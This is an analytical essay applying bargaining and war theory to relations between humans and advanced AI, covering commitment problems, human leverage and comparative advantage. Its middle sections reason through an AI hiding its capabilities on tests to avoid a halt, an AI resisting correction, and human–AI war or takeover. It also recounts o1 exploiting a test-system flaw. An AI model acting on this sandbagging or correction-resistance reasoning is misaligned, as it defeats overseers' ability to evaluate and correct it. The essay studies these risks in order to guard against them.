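All these models assume that people accept any offer that leaves them better off than refusing. Experiments with the *ultimatum game* show that they often don't. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept 1 out of 100. In typical experiments, most proposers offer between 40 and 50, and responders reject about half of the offers below 20.

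People who are known to reject insulting offers tend to get better ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a responder has a 60% chance of rejecting an offer of 1 out of 100 and always accepts 50. The proposer would get 39.6 on average by offering 1 and 50 by splitting equally, so even a selfish proposer does better with the equal split. Fear of rejection is only one reason for generosity, since many people give something even when the other player can't refuse, though usually less.

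Experiments on outside options give mixed results. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested whether an outside option matters only when a bargainer would leave to take it. This rule predicted behaviour well compared with the conventional use of Nash's solution. Kahn and Munighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied the players' patience, their outside options, the chance of the talks ending and who went first. Their results largely contradicted the theory, and the players often wasted some of the available money. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this. Still, behaviour tended to change in the predicted direction when these conditions changed.

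The theory also predicts that a proposer who can leave right after a rejection will get much more than one who can't. *Opting Out* (Sloof, 2005) confirmed this, but only after allowing for the many players who disliked unequal outcomes. So people in weak positions seem to do somewhat better than the simplest models predict, although the stronger position is still an advantage.

The ultimatum game is unusually favourable to the responder, because a refusal leaves the proposer with nothing. Suppose the weaker side refuses any offer below 20 out of 100. A proposer who gets nothing without a deal will offer 20 and keep 80. But if the proposer gets 90 without a deal, it won't offer 20, and the weaker side ends up with nothing. It could have had 5, since the proposer would still have kept 95. If the proposer gets 99.9 without a deal, it loses at most 0.1 when the weaker side refuses.

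Refusals therefore hurt a dominant party when it needs something that it can't seize or easily replace. An armed band can take grain from an unwilling village, but it is harder to force a good harvest out of people who work slowly and hide their seed. A mine owner with a queue of applicants can ignore one angry miner, but a walkout by the only people who can run the pumps could flood the mine. An AI that relied on people to run its power stations would be similarly vulnerable until it had machines that could do the work.

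A refusal can also be worthwhile for the weaker side if the dominant party expects to make similar offers to many others. Suppose a company loses 1 for each village that rejects its terms, and one village's rejection would lead 30 others to do the same. The company would then lose 31, so it might improve an offer it would otherwise have left unchanged. This depends on the other villages hearing about the refusal and being willing to follow it, so the weaker parties again have to coordinate.

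### Worse off than if they had never met

In Nash's 1950 paper, neither side can affect the other without its consent, so failed talks leave both sides as they were. Neither side would then accept an agreement that made it worse off than if they had never met. But if one side can harm the other without its consent, failed talks can leave the weaker side worse off than before, so it may accept an agreement that also leaves it worse off.

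Suppose a village harvests 100 units of grain each year, and an armed band threatens to burn half the harvest unless the village pays. The attack would cost the band 5 units. The disagreement payoffs are 50 for the village and −5 for the band, so Nash's solution gives the village 77.5 and the band 22.5. Both sides prefer this agreement to a fight, and it is efficient in the economist's sense that no other division would make one side better off without making the other worse off. But it leaves the village 22.5 units worse off than if the band had never come.

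The same thing can happen without threats. Suppose a company moves into the valley and outbids the villagers for water, so that they would earn only 50 without a deal. Together, the village and the company could produce 300. If the company would earn 80 on its own, the villagers get 135 from an agreement, more than the 100 they had before. If the company would earn 240 on its own, they get only 55, because the company has less to gain from a deal. The valley is three times as rich in both cases, so economic growth doesn't guarantee that the villagers benefit.

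Mohseni compares deals between humans and AI with the pre-AI baseline, but doesn't claim that this is the right standard for judging the relationship. Someone who cares about fair shares might object even to a deal that gave the villagers 101 out of 300.

What the weaker side should compare a deal with depends on the decision it faces. Once the company controls the water, the villagers should accept its offer of 55, because refusing would leave them at the disagreement point, with 50. But when they are still deciding whether to sell the company its first plot of land, they should compare the 55 they expect to end up with to the 100 they already have.

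## Why do agreements fail when one side is growing stronger?

Before selling the company its first plot of land, the villagers could ask it to promise them a fair share of whatever the valley later produces. The company might want to make that promise, because the villagers may not sell without it. But once the company controls the water, it can get their cooperation for 55, and nobody will be able to make it pay more. The villagers can foresee this, so the promise is worth little to them.

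A side that is growing stronger can't bind its future self to keep an agreement, which is known as a commitment problem. The declining side may therefore prefer to fight now, or to stop the other side's growth while it still can. This can happen even if both sides know the odds of winning a fight, neither hides its aims, and both would gain from a deal that lasted.

### A war today to avoid a bad peace tomorrow

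Suppose two sides have 1 unit to divide today and another tomorrow. The declining side would win a war with probability 0.8 today but only 0.1 tomorrow, and the winner takes everything from then on. Whenever the war happens, it reduces the declining side's total payoff by 0.2 and the rising side's by 0.1.

If the declining side fights today, it has an 80% chance of getting both units. Fighting is therefore worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.4.

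Under peace, the declining side can get at most the whole unit today. Tomorrow, war would be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the rising side, so the rising side won't settle for less and can believably promise to leave only 0.2. The best believable peace is therefore worth 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 to the declining side. War today is worth more than that, so the declining side attacks even if the rising side offers to give up everything today.

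War gives the declining side an average of 1.4 and the rising side 0.3, so together they get 1.7 out of a possible 2. Both would prefer a deal that gave the declining side the whole unit today and half of tomorrow's, because the declining side would then get 1.5 and the rising side 0.5. But when tomorrow came, the rising side would refuse to hand over the half.

Baliga and Sjöström point out that if the rising side borrowed another 0.2 to pay the declining side today, the lender would face the same problem, because it would have no way to make the rising side repay once that side is strong.

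### How large a shift is too large

Fearon described this cause of war in the same 1995 paper that set out the range of peaceful settlements. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found a general condition for it. If nobody can enforce agreements, the declining side fights now when

D > N + w(L − R).

D is what fighting now is worth to the declining side, and R is what fighting later will be worth to the rising side. N is the amount in dispute now, and L is the amount in dispute later. The weight w, which was 1 in the example, is the value of a later gain compared with the same gain now. The right-hand side is everything the rising side has now plus whatever it couldn't take by force later.

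In Powell's equivalent version of the condition, the sides fight if the shift in power is larger than what they would save by not fighting. In the example, the value of war to the rising side grows from 0.3 today to 0.8 tomorrow, a shift of 0.5, while fighting today would waste only 0.3.

Only the declining side's chance of winning tomorrow changes in the table. Fighting today is still worth 1.4. The last column assumes that the declining side gets the whole unit today and that the rising side can dictate tomorrow's terms.

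| Declining side's chance of winning tomorrow | Best believable peace | Peace if the rising side dictates tomorrow's terms |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.0 |

If the chance falls below 30%, no way of bargaining can prevent the war. Between 30% and 60%, the outcome depends on who sets the terms tomorrow. In Fearon's model the rising side always sets the terms, so a fairly small shift in power can cause a war.

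Higher costs of war can also prevent it. If a war tomorrow would cost the rising side 0.3 instead of 0.1, it would leave the declining side up to 0.4, and the best believable peace would be as good for the declining side as fighting. Leverage that the declining side keeps after the shift in power can therefore prevent a war before the shift. If a war today would cost the declining side 0.5 instead of 0.2, fighting would be worth only 1.1 to it, and it would accept the peace even though the peace would be no better than before.

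The declining side fears the peace it would have to accept later, and Fearon stresses that it doesn't need to fear an attack. In the example, if the rising side demanded the whole unit tomorrow, the declining side would give it up without a fight, because a war then would be worth less than nothing to it. The declining side has a commitment problem too, because it can't bind itself to fight tomorrow over a bad offer. If it could, it might get the full 0.2 instead of nothing, though in this example that would still be too little.

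### States that feared a rival's growth

In 1914, German leaders worried about how quickly Russia's army was growing. Even if Russia never attacked, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans and threatened the stability of Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. He doesn't think fear of a stronger Russia caused the First World War by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. But the fear probably made them more willing to risk a war.

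A concession can also shift power by itself. In 1939, Stalin wanted Finland to give up some tiny islands that he apparently thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. Both sides may have lost much more in the war than the islands were worth.

Two countries competing to build advanced AI could end up in a similar position. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that the country falling behind would attack. Its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they may be unable to destroy the rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear-armed country over research that looks harmless. Leaders could quickly come to take superintelligence seriously as AI systems improve, but attacking a nuclear power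 would still be dangerous.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks whether the United States could credibly promise not to trample its rivals if AI gave it a decisive advantage. If the rivals were almost sure it would gain such an advantage and use it against them, a believable promise would probably take a large political effort and new technology. If they were less sure, partial reassurance could be enough. In the two-period example, suppose the declining side thinks its odds are equally likely to fall to 10% or stay at 80%. The best believable peace is then worth 1.55 on average to that side, so it would wait.

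### War between people and human-level AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) applies these ideas to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours and can plan around others' decisions. He argues that the common causes of war would be unusually strong between such systems and humanity.

One cause is disagreement about who would win a war, which can leave no settlement that both sides would accept. AI makes such disagreement more likely because test scores are hard to convert into odds of winning a war, and there are no past wars between humans and AI to learn from. Two uncertain sides could still agree on the odds, but Goldstein expects humans and AI to analyse the evidence differently. He also thinks many people will assume that AI systems can only ever be obedient tools, which would make a human victory look certain to them.

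Agreements also fail because power shifts. AI systems improve as developers use more data and computing power, and they sometimes gain abilities suddenly. If they also get better at improving AI, their chance of winning a conflict with people could rise very fast. People would then have little time to find allies or build defences, and little reason to expect an AI to keep to terms agreed today.

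Some of the most important things to bargain over would also shift power. An AI becomes stronger if people let it improve itself even a little, and weaker if it accepts an off-switch. Baliga and Sjöström describe the same difficulty in civil wars, where a settlement usually requires the rebels to disarm, which removes their means of enforcing it.

Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit. He gives the following payoffs to one side:

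| | Other side limits the war | Other side fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| This side limits the war | 0.4 | 0 |
| This side fights a total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A side does better by limiting the war only if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the other will do the same. Human armies have sometimes limited wars by stopping at a coast or sparing each other's cities. An AI might have no cities, civilians or territory for humans to spare in return. Even tit for tat, in which each side treats the other as it was treated, requires both to recognise what counts as the same treatment.

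His proposed remedies include better tests of what AI systems can do, a cap on how fast they improve, legal rights for AI, and perhaps a physical territory for them in a place such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. Better tests would help with disagreements about the odds but not with the commitment problem, and better information can make conflict more likely. In Powell's account of the 1930s, Britain became more willing to fight Germany as it grew surer of Hitler's aims, because it learned that he wanted more than it was willing to concede.

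Goldstein limits all of this to AI with roughly human-level power. He thinks models of bargaining and war don't apply to a much stronger AI, just as they don't apply to people who step on anthills, because the stronger side loses almost nothing in the conflict. In the two-period example, a side that will be able to take everything tomorrow without losing anything can't believably promise to leave some for the other side. The best peace it can believably offer is worth exactly 1 to the other side, all of it today. His paper is therefore mainly about a possibly short period before superintelligence.

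### When people would halt development

Humans might not need to fight an AI if they could stop developing more powerful ones. Mohseni models the choice of whether to stop in two periods. Humans and an AI first reach an agreement. Humans can then halt the transition to a more capable AI and keep the present terms, or let it continue and bargain again when the AI is more capable and needs them less.

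Humans will halt AI development if the later agreement would leave them worse off than the present one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humans now get 70 and the AI gets 30. If development continued, there would be 300 to share, but the AI would need to give humans only 40, so humans halt development. Both sides would be better off if development continued and humans got 80, leaving 220 for the AI. If the AI could commit to that division, humans would have no reason to stop.

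If the AI cares enough about humans, solving the problem doesn't require a binding promise, but a moderate amount of concern can make the problem worse. In one of Mohseni's examples, the AI gives some weight to human welfare and the rest to its own goal. The percentages below are the shares of possible later situations in which humans halt even though both sides could have gained by continuing.

| Weight on human welfare | Wasteful halts |
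|---|---|
| 0% | 65% |
| 80% | 86% |
| 99% | 43% |
| 99.8% or more | 0% |

At a weight of 80%, the AI already gives humans such a good deal in the first period that they have more to lose by continuing. A much more capable AI with the same weight would have to give up much more to leave humans as well off. These figures depend on the numbers Mohseni chose and on how the model measures each side's welfare, so they don't estimate how likely a halt is.

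The model also assumes that humans act as one, can foresee the later terms and lose nothing they already have by halting. In reality, a company that halted could lose its customers to one that didn't. A halt might therefore need the same kind of collective action as the ten villages' defence, and people might fail to halt even when halting is their best choice in the model.

### Why a capable AI might hide its abilities

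People who plan to halt at the right moment need to know how capable the AI has become. Mohseni also finds that an AI may have good reason to hide its capabilities during the transition, whatever its goals.

Suppose people can't tell which AI systems have good aims, and a highly capable AI has a 70% chance of bringing them a gain of 10 and a 30% chance of bringing them a loss of 40. That is an average loss of 5, so they halt any AI they know to be highly capable. Suppose also that being allowed to continue is worth 10 to the AI, and that it loses 2 by deliberately doing badly on tests to hide its capability. If the tests catch 30% of attempts, hiding is worth 7 − 2 = 5 on average. An honest AI gets nothing, because people halt it. Hiding is worse for the AI than honesty only when the tests catch more than 80% of attempts.

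An AI that cares about people has the same reason to hide its abilities. It may have more reason, because it expects people to benefit if it continues. In this model, people who catch an AI hiding its abilities learn that it is capable, but not whether its aims are good.

The result holds only if an AI's ability tells people nothing about its aims, people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and highly capable AIs are fairly rare. In the example, if people expect a gain of 2 from a less capable AI, at most about 36% of systems can be highly capable. Above that, people would stop trusting low scores. Mohseni cites research showing that developers can make language models underperform on purpose. This is evidence that AI systems could hide their abilities, but not that they would choose to.

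The assumption about aligned AI seems to be the weakest. In the model, such an AI values being allowed to continue and has only a modest aversion to deception. An AI that cared a great deal about honesty, or about letting people decide, might reveal its abilities. Developers could also reduce the incentive to hide them. Mohseni recommends not basing the decision to halt development on capability alone, since an AI that expects a high score to end its development has an incentive to score low.

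### What might hold the stronger side to its word

A slower shift in power makes peace easier. In the table of tomorrow's odds, the declining side has no reason to attack if its chance of winning falls only from 80% to 60%. Baliga and Sjöström study a related case in which resources are themselves a source of power. If power changes smoothly as resources change hands, one side can demand them a little at a time, keeping each demand small enough that the other would rather concede than fight. The two sides never go to war, but the conceding side keeps losing resources until it has no more than it could secure by fighting. If a single transfer would suddenly shift power, the two sides may fight over it.

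So gradual change can prevent a war without protecting the weaker side's share. People would get reasonable terms because they could still resist, and they would lose those terms as they lost that ability. Gradual change would protect them in the long run only if it stopped while they still had some leverage.

The rising side can also give up part of its new strength. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, so that the rivals had less reason to attack. In the two-period example, the rising side could make peace as good as war for the declining side by disarming until its chance of winning tomorrow was only 70%. An AI might similarly accept a limit on the number of its copies or the computing power it uses. The limit has to last, because one that the AI could later remove without anyone being able to object would be no more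 reliable than a promise.

*Repeated dealing* often makes people keep their word, because someone who cheats loses future business. But it doesn't help when cheating eliminates the victim, who then can't retaliate by refusing to cooperate. Fearon's example is two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, although each would most like to shoot the other in the back.

A stronger side that doesn't fear punishment might still keep an agreement for the sake of future trade. Suppose an AI gains 5 a year from trading with people and could gain 100 by seizing everything they own. If it values each year's gain at 90% of the previous year's, the trade is worth 50 in total, so it breaks the agreement. At 98%, the trade is worth 250, so it keeps the agreement. But if its gain from trade then fell to 1 a year, the total would be only 50 even at 98%, and it would break the agreement.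 Future trade therefore gives the AI enough reason to keep the agreement only while people supply something valuable that it can't seize or make for itself.

Concern for its reputation could restrain an AI that no longer needs the people it is dealing with. Baliga and Sjöström mention that some long-lived authoritarian leaders have built a reputation for sharing the benefits of power with their opponents. But for this to work, somebody else must be able to see how the AI treats people, expect similar treatment and withhold something the AI wants. Other countries or other AI systems might do this, but concern for its reputation would not restrain an AI that needed nothing from any of them.

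Machines might be able to make commitments that humans can't. A head of state can't prove what he will want in ten years, but engineers might be able to inspect an AI's program or build a limit into it. The AI could welcome such inspection or limits while people were still able to stop it. In the two-period example, the rising side gets 0.5 if it can bind itself to leave the other side half of tomorrow's unit, compared with the 0.3 it expects from war.

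For this to work, people would have to understand the AI well enough to know that the limit was real. Goldstein says they currently have little insight into how AI systems will pursue their goals. The limit would also have to survive every later change to the system and apply to any successor it built. Mohseni adds that an outside enforcer would have to bind a party that may become able to outthink it. If the enforcer is another AI, people depend on that AI's goals instead. If the limit is within the AI, it is a form of alignment, so engineers have to solve at least part of the problem that the agreement was supposed to make less urgent.

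Timing also matters, because the parties bargain over the terms of a binding commitment. An AI that no longer feared a halt might still be able to bind itself, but it would have little reason to choose generous terms. Mohseni therefore concludes that people should build commitment devices while they can still stop the transition.

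## Why might a superintelligence have no need to bargain with humans?

People who wait too long to seek a binding commitment from an AI may find that they have nothing left to bargain with. The argument that a superintelligence would have no need to bargain runs as follows:

1. An AI that doesn't care about people will agree to leave them resources only if they have leverage over it.
2. People have leverage if the AI needs something they supply, or if they can harm it.
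3. As the AI becomes more capable, it needs people less, and the harm they can do becomes small compared with what it can produce.
4. A sufficiently capable AI that doesn't care about people will therefore see no reason to agree to leave them anything.

Mohseni derives a precise version of the first claim from a model in which leverage has these two sources. But Mohseni assumes, rather than derives, that growing capability erodes both.

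### What an AI would pay for human help

Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. Humans get a share x and the AI gets the rest. Human welfare is

1 − e^(−sx),

where s is how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their welfare was about 0.63. AI raises s. If s is 10, humans can reach the same welfare with only a tenth of the resources, so the share they need to match the pre-AI baseline is 0.1.

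The AI's capability, κ, is how much it achieves towards its own goal per unit of resources when humans help it. Without help, it achieves a fraction θ of that amount, so θ measures the AI's independence, from 0 if it can do nothing without humans to 1 if it doesn't need them at all. Humans can help only if they have enough resources to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. Suppose this takes a 0.03 share of all resources.

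If κ is 100 and θ is 0.8, the AI can produce 80 by taking everything and working alone. If it leaves humans a share x and they help, it gets 100 × (1 − x), so it gains from their help as long as x is less than 0.2. Any share between 0.1 and 0.2 would leave both sides better off than without each other, even though the AI doesn't care about humans.

If θ is 0.95, the AI can produce 95% of the joint output alone, so it won't give humans more than a 0.05 share. Human welfare would then be at most 0.39, below the 0.63 that humans had before AI. An exchange can benefit both sides only if 1 − θ is larger than both the share humans need to match their welfare before AI and the share needed to sustain their work.

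This condition doesn't depend on the AI's capability. If κ doubles to 200 and θ stays at 0.8, the AI produces 160 alone instead of 80, but human help is also worth twice as much to it, so it would still give up a share of up to 0.2. Humans can offset some of the AI's independence by becoming more productive. If s rose to 50, they would need a share of only 0.02 to match the baseline, and even an AI with θ at 0.95 could gain by leaving them enough. But if θ is 1, the AI loses by leaving them any share at all.

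### What humans could gain by threatening harm

Humans have a second source of leverage if they can damage the AI. Mohseni calls this damage γ and measures it as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources and human help. If κ is 100 and humans could destroy 8 units of output, γ is 0.08. With θ at 0.95, a failed negotiation would leave the AI with 95 − 8 = 87, so it would give up as much as 0.13 to reach a deal, which is more than the 0.1 humans need.

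If κ then doubles and humans can still destroy only 8 units, γ falls to 0.04. A failed negotiation would leave the AI with 190 − 8 = 182 out of a possible 200, so it would concede at most 0.09 of the total. The table shows how this maximum, 1 − θ + γ, depends on all three quantities.

| Capability (κ) | Independence (θ) | Output humans could destroy | γ | Most the AI would concede | Can humans match the baseline? |
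|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | No |
| 100 | 0.95 | 8 | 0.08 | 0.13 | Yes |
| 200 | 0.95 | 8 | 0.04 | 0.09 | No |
| 200 | 0.95 | 16 | 0.08 | 0.13 | Yes |

The last row shows that humans keep this leverage if the damage they can do grows as fast as the AI's output. But this leverage also gives the AI a reason to remove it. In the fourth row, an AI that leaves humans the 0.1 they need produces at most 90, but it would produce 95 if they were helpless or absent. Mohseni still recommends preserving humans' ability to impose costs, because it is the only leverage they would have over an AI that no longer needed them.

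### Why humans may get less than the AI could afford

The AI need not offer the most it would be willing to concede. Suppose θ is 0.8 and human welfare would fall by half, to 0.32, if bargaining failed. An AI with all the bargaining power would leave humans a share of about 0.04, just enough for them to accept and keep working, although it would have been willing to concede nearly 0.2. Humans would be half as well off as before AI, even though the AI still depended on them.

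Mohseni worked through an example in which humans need a third of the resources and the AI's independence and bargaining power rise together. Terms that would benefit both sides existed until the AI was about 67% independent. But humans fell below the baseline when it was only about 34% independent, because by then it could drive a harder bargain. In a search over thousands of combinations of parameter values, such terms existed in 62% of cases, and in 37% the two sides reached them without the AI caring about humans. These percentages depend on the range of values searched, so they aren't estimates of what is likely to happen.

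Competition could raise or lower what humans receive for their help. If several AIs wanted human partners, they might bid the human share up to 1 − θ, but they wouldn't bid more than the help was worth. Humans would also compete with each other. If the AI could get the same input from any of several identical groups, the groups would undercut one another until the winner got no more than it would have had without a deal.

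A group that controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as the supply of chips, would do much better. In another of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls such an input and stays above the baseline until the AI is more than 90% independent, even if the AI cares nothing for anyone. To stay above the baseline when the AI is only 50% independent, the rest need it to care a great deal about their welfare. The gap comes from assuming that most people have less bargaining power and more to lose if the talks fail, which seems realistic for people who are easy to replace.

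### How much an AI would have to care

Once θ is 1 and humans can do no damage, they can match the baseline only if the AI cares about them. Mohseni uses α for the weight the AI puts on human welfare and 1 − α for the weight it puts on its own goal.

If κ is 100, leaving humans a share of 0.1 costs the AI 10 units of its goal and raises human welfare from zero to 0.63. The AI prefers this to leaving them nothing only if

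α × 0.63 > (1 − α) × 10,

which requires α to be above 94%. An AI with all the bargaining power needs to care slightly more, because it can choose whatever share it likes best and might stop short of 0.1. It will go as far as 0.1 only if, at that point, it still values a little more human welfare above what it gives up to provide it.

| Capability (κ) | Least α needed under any way of bargaining | α needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
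|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 21% |
| 10 | 61% | 73% |
| 100 | 94.1% | 96.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 99.6% |

The required weight approaches 100% because a more capable AI gives up more of its goal by leaving humans the same share. This relies on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as the AI becomes more capable, the value to it of an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to what that unit is worth to humans at the baseline.

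The premise could be false. An AI that wanted to solve a particular problem might have little use for more resources once it had solved it. Humans might also learn to live on less as quickly as the AI found new uses for the rest. If κ rises from 100 to 1,000 while s rises from 10 to 100, the required weight in the last column stays at 96.5%. Mohseni doubts that this could continue indefinitely, because technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need only up to a point.

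In the cases Mohseni examined where humans were in a very weak position, the typical required weight on human welfare was 98% if the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability and 51% if it didn't. The claim that an AI must be almost perfectly aligned therefore depends heavily on the AI's goal. The exact percentages mean little, because they depend on the units used for human welfare and the AI's goal.

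Humans may also want to be able to correct the AI. An AI pursuing its own goal has a reason to resist, since a correction could stop it from achieving that goal. Mohseni shows that humans who value being able to correct the AI enough need it to care about them somewhat, even if its goal is limited. They need it to care more when their corrections are more likely to work, because the AI then has more to lose by accepting them.

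### Hot dogs, buns and land

A country can gain from trade even if its neighbour is better at producing everything. Economists call this principle *comparative advantage*, and it goes back to David Ricardo. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2024) illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania |
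|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia gives Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, or two buns per hot dog. Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it needs to make one hot dog, so it saves time by buying hot dogs at this price. Sylvania could make only 1.5 buns in the time it needs to make one hot dog, so it saves time by selling them. Sylvania has a comparative advantage in hot dogs, although Freedonia makes them faster.

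Mohseni accepts that comparative advantage means human work adds something, so θ is below 1. Some people conclude from comparative advantage that humans will always have something to sell to a superintelligence, but humans match the baseline only if their work adds more than the share of resources they need. For example, Freedonia saves one hour out of 26 by trading, or about 4%, so it wouldn't give up a tenth of its resources to trade.

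The calculation also compares trade only with isolation. If Freedonia could save ten hours by seizing Sylvania's farmland, it would still gain from trade, but it would gain more from conquest. Yudkowsky gives the example of Europeans in the Americas, who could profit from trade with Native Americans but often valued their land more than their labour.

Comparative advantage also does not guarantee that the weaker side can earn enough to live on. Suppose a field can either feed one worker, who makes goods worth 5 to an AI, or hold machines that make goods worth 50. The AI does better with the machines, even if the worker has the most suitable job. The textbook example assumes that both countries' workers survive no matter what they earn.

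Comparative advantage may not guarantee that people would benefit much from trade with a superintelligence. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) models an economy with humans and many AI agents, and finds that much more powerful agents bring no economic benefit to the humans or to weaker AI agents.

### A small share of the sunlight

A superintelligence could surround the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere. Yudkowsky disagrees with people who expect it to leave a gap for Earth because Earth intercepts only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Being able to afford $77 doesn't give Arnault a reason to pay it.

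People might offer to buy Earth's sunlight from the AI. Yudkowsky compares this to trying to sell Bernard Arnault a cookie for $77. Even if the cookie were worth that much to him, he wouldn't pay $77 if he could buy one for less elsewhere. Similarly, humans would have to use the sunlight to produce something the AI valued more than whatever it could make with the same light.

Mohseni's model supports the point that the size of the Solar System doesn't protect Earth if each extra unit of resources is as useful to the AI as the last. Suppose Earth's sunlight would add 10 units to the AI's goal. The AI loses those 10 units by leaving a gap for the sunlight, whether it controls one star or a billion. It therefore leaves the gap only if α, the weight it gives human welfare, is above 94%. But if the AI has so much energy that Earth's sunlight would add only 0.001 units, α needs to be only about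 0.2%. The small amount of sunlight at stake therefore helps humans if the AI's goal has steeply diminishing returns and the AI cares about them at least a little.

Yudkowsky expects AI developers to build systems that want more. If a company's AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider this a failure and build another. Training an AI on harder problems also tends to make it more persistent. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to break into a program, but the program had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system and used it to start a new copy of the program that output the answer.

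The o1 example is good evidence that training can produce persistence, but weaker evidence that an AI would want unlimited resources, because o1 was still working on the task its testers had set. Yudkowsky also argues that an AI with modest aims might build a more ambitious successor, since that could be an easy way to achieve them. So even if the first AI is easily satisfied, it is risky to rely on that.

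### Could a shortage of computing power protect people's jobs?

AI might remain too scarce to do all the work it does better than people. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noah Smith, 2024) argues that people could then keep well-paid jobs. Suppose a certain amount of computing power could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the computing power as a doctor gives up $1,000, so the human should see the patient, even though the AI is the better doctor.

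Extending the example shows what limits the doctor's pay. Replacing her would take a fifth as much computing power, which could earn $400 doing engineering work, so nobody wants to replace her and she can charge up to $200. But suppose companies build so many data centres that the original amount of computing power now earns only $100 in its next best use. Replacing the doctor then costs $20, and nobody has a reason to pay her more.

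Smith replies that more AI also makes society richer, which raises the value of the best uses of computing power. This could happen, but demand is not guaranteed to keep up with supply. In the model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), even AI that only matches average human ability can lower wages without reducing employment, because companies can make more of it, which lowers the price of what it produces. Fortune (2026) describes a more hopeful analysis by a Yale economist, in which a skill is worth what the computing power needed to copy it could earn elsewhere. He finds that if computing power and human skill were the only scarce resources, average wages would be higher than before AI, although labour would play a smaller role in the economy.

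But people also need land and energy, which are scarce too, so Smith makes an exception to his own argument. If companies can turn more energy into more computing power, they might bid up energy prices until people can't afford fuel or food. He notes that farm businesses already use most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short.

Smith thinks this may not happen, because chip factories are a bottleneck too. The cost of building one has doubled about every four years, while energy prices have changed little. When he republished the essay in 2026, he described the danger as AI taking too much land and energy, and called for laws to limit data centres' use of them.

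Those laws would work only if governments could enforce them. Smith also assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, though he worries that AI may come to own itself. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026), he compares living alongside AI to sleeping next to a tiger. His argument about jobs therefore applies best while people still control AI, and it gives little reason to expect good terms from a superintelligence that could ignore human laws.

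### What happened to horses

Horses were still useful for pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but they were no longer worth keeping. *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) gives a count of 26.5 million horses and mules in the United States in 1915 and 3.1 million in 1960, a fall of 88%. Smith points out that their feed was getting cheaper. But land for stables in cities and people's time had become too valuable to spend on them.

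In 1966, the economist Wassily Leontief used the horses' decline to warn of what technology could do to human workers. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts that his warning seemed to be coming true in 1982, when American unemployment passed 10% after rising from one business cycle to the next. The trend then ended. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that people differ from horses because they can use new technology themselves. A farm worker could become more productive by learning to drive a tractor, while a horse could only compete with it.

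This difference matters as long as machines need operators, but it would disappear if an AI could run the machines better and more cheaply than any person. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* acknowledges a difference that may last longer, which is that AI could make people much cheaper to support. Tractors did less to reduce the cost of keeping a horse. People also own property and vote, while horses had no say in how their owners used them. These rights could protect people from losing their income the way horses lost their work, but only while someone enforces them.

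The number of American horses later recovered. Kilby cites a survey that estimated 9.2 million in 2003, most of them kept for recreation and companionship. Horses came back because people enjoyed having them, a motive that in Mohseni's terms is closer to care than to exchange.

### Does bargaining need a balance of power?

Bengio and colleagues think a superintelligence would probably destroy the balance of power that deals depend on. They think AI would be more like an invasive species than a predator, because developers are designing it to do the things people do. A predator endangers itself if it hunts its prey to extinction. An invasive species instead competes with native species, and those that lose often survive only in a smaller role, if at all. The stronger species doesn't have to be hostile, since humans are driving many other species to extinction without meaning to.

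In biology, some partners have also become unnecessary. Most complex cells depend on small structures called mitochondria, but Mohseni cites a microbe, *Monocercomonoides*, that lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do the work it needed them for. Other hosts have kept theirs, but most of the mitochondria's genes have moved into the host cell's nucleus, which gives the host control over them. Even a lasting partnership between unequal parties may therefore be one the weaker party wouldn't have chosen.

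As with the two nuclear-armed countries, the two sides don't seem to need equal strength to bargain. Humans who could destroy only 8 units of the AI's output had enough leverage to get the share they needed.

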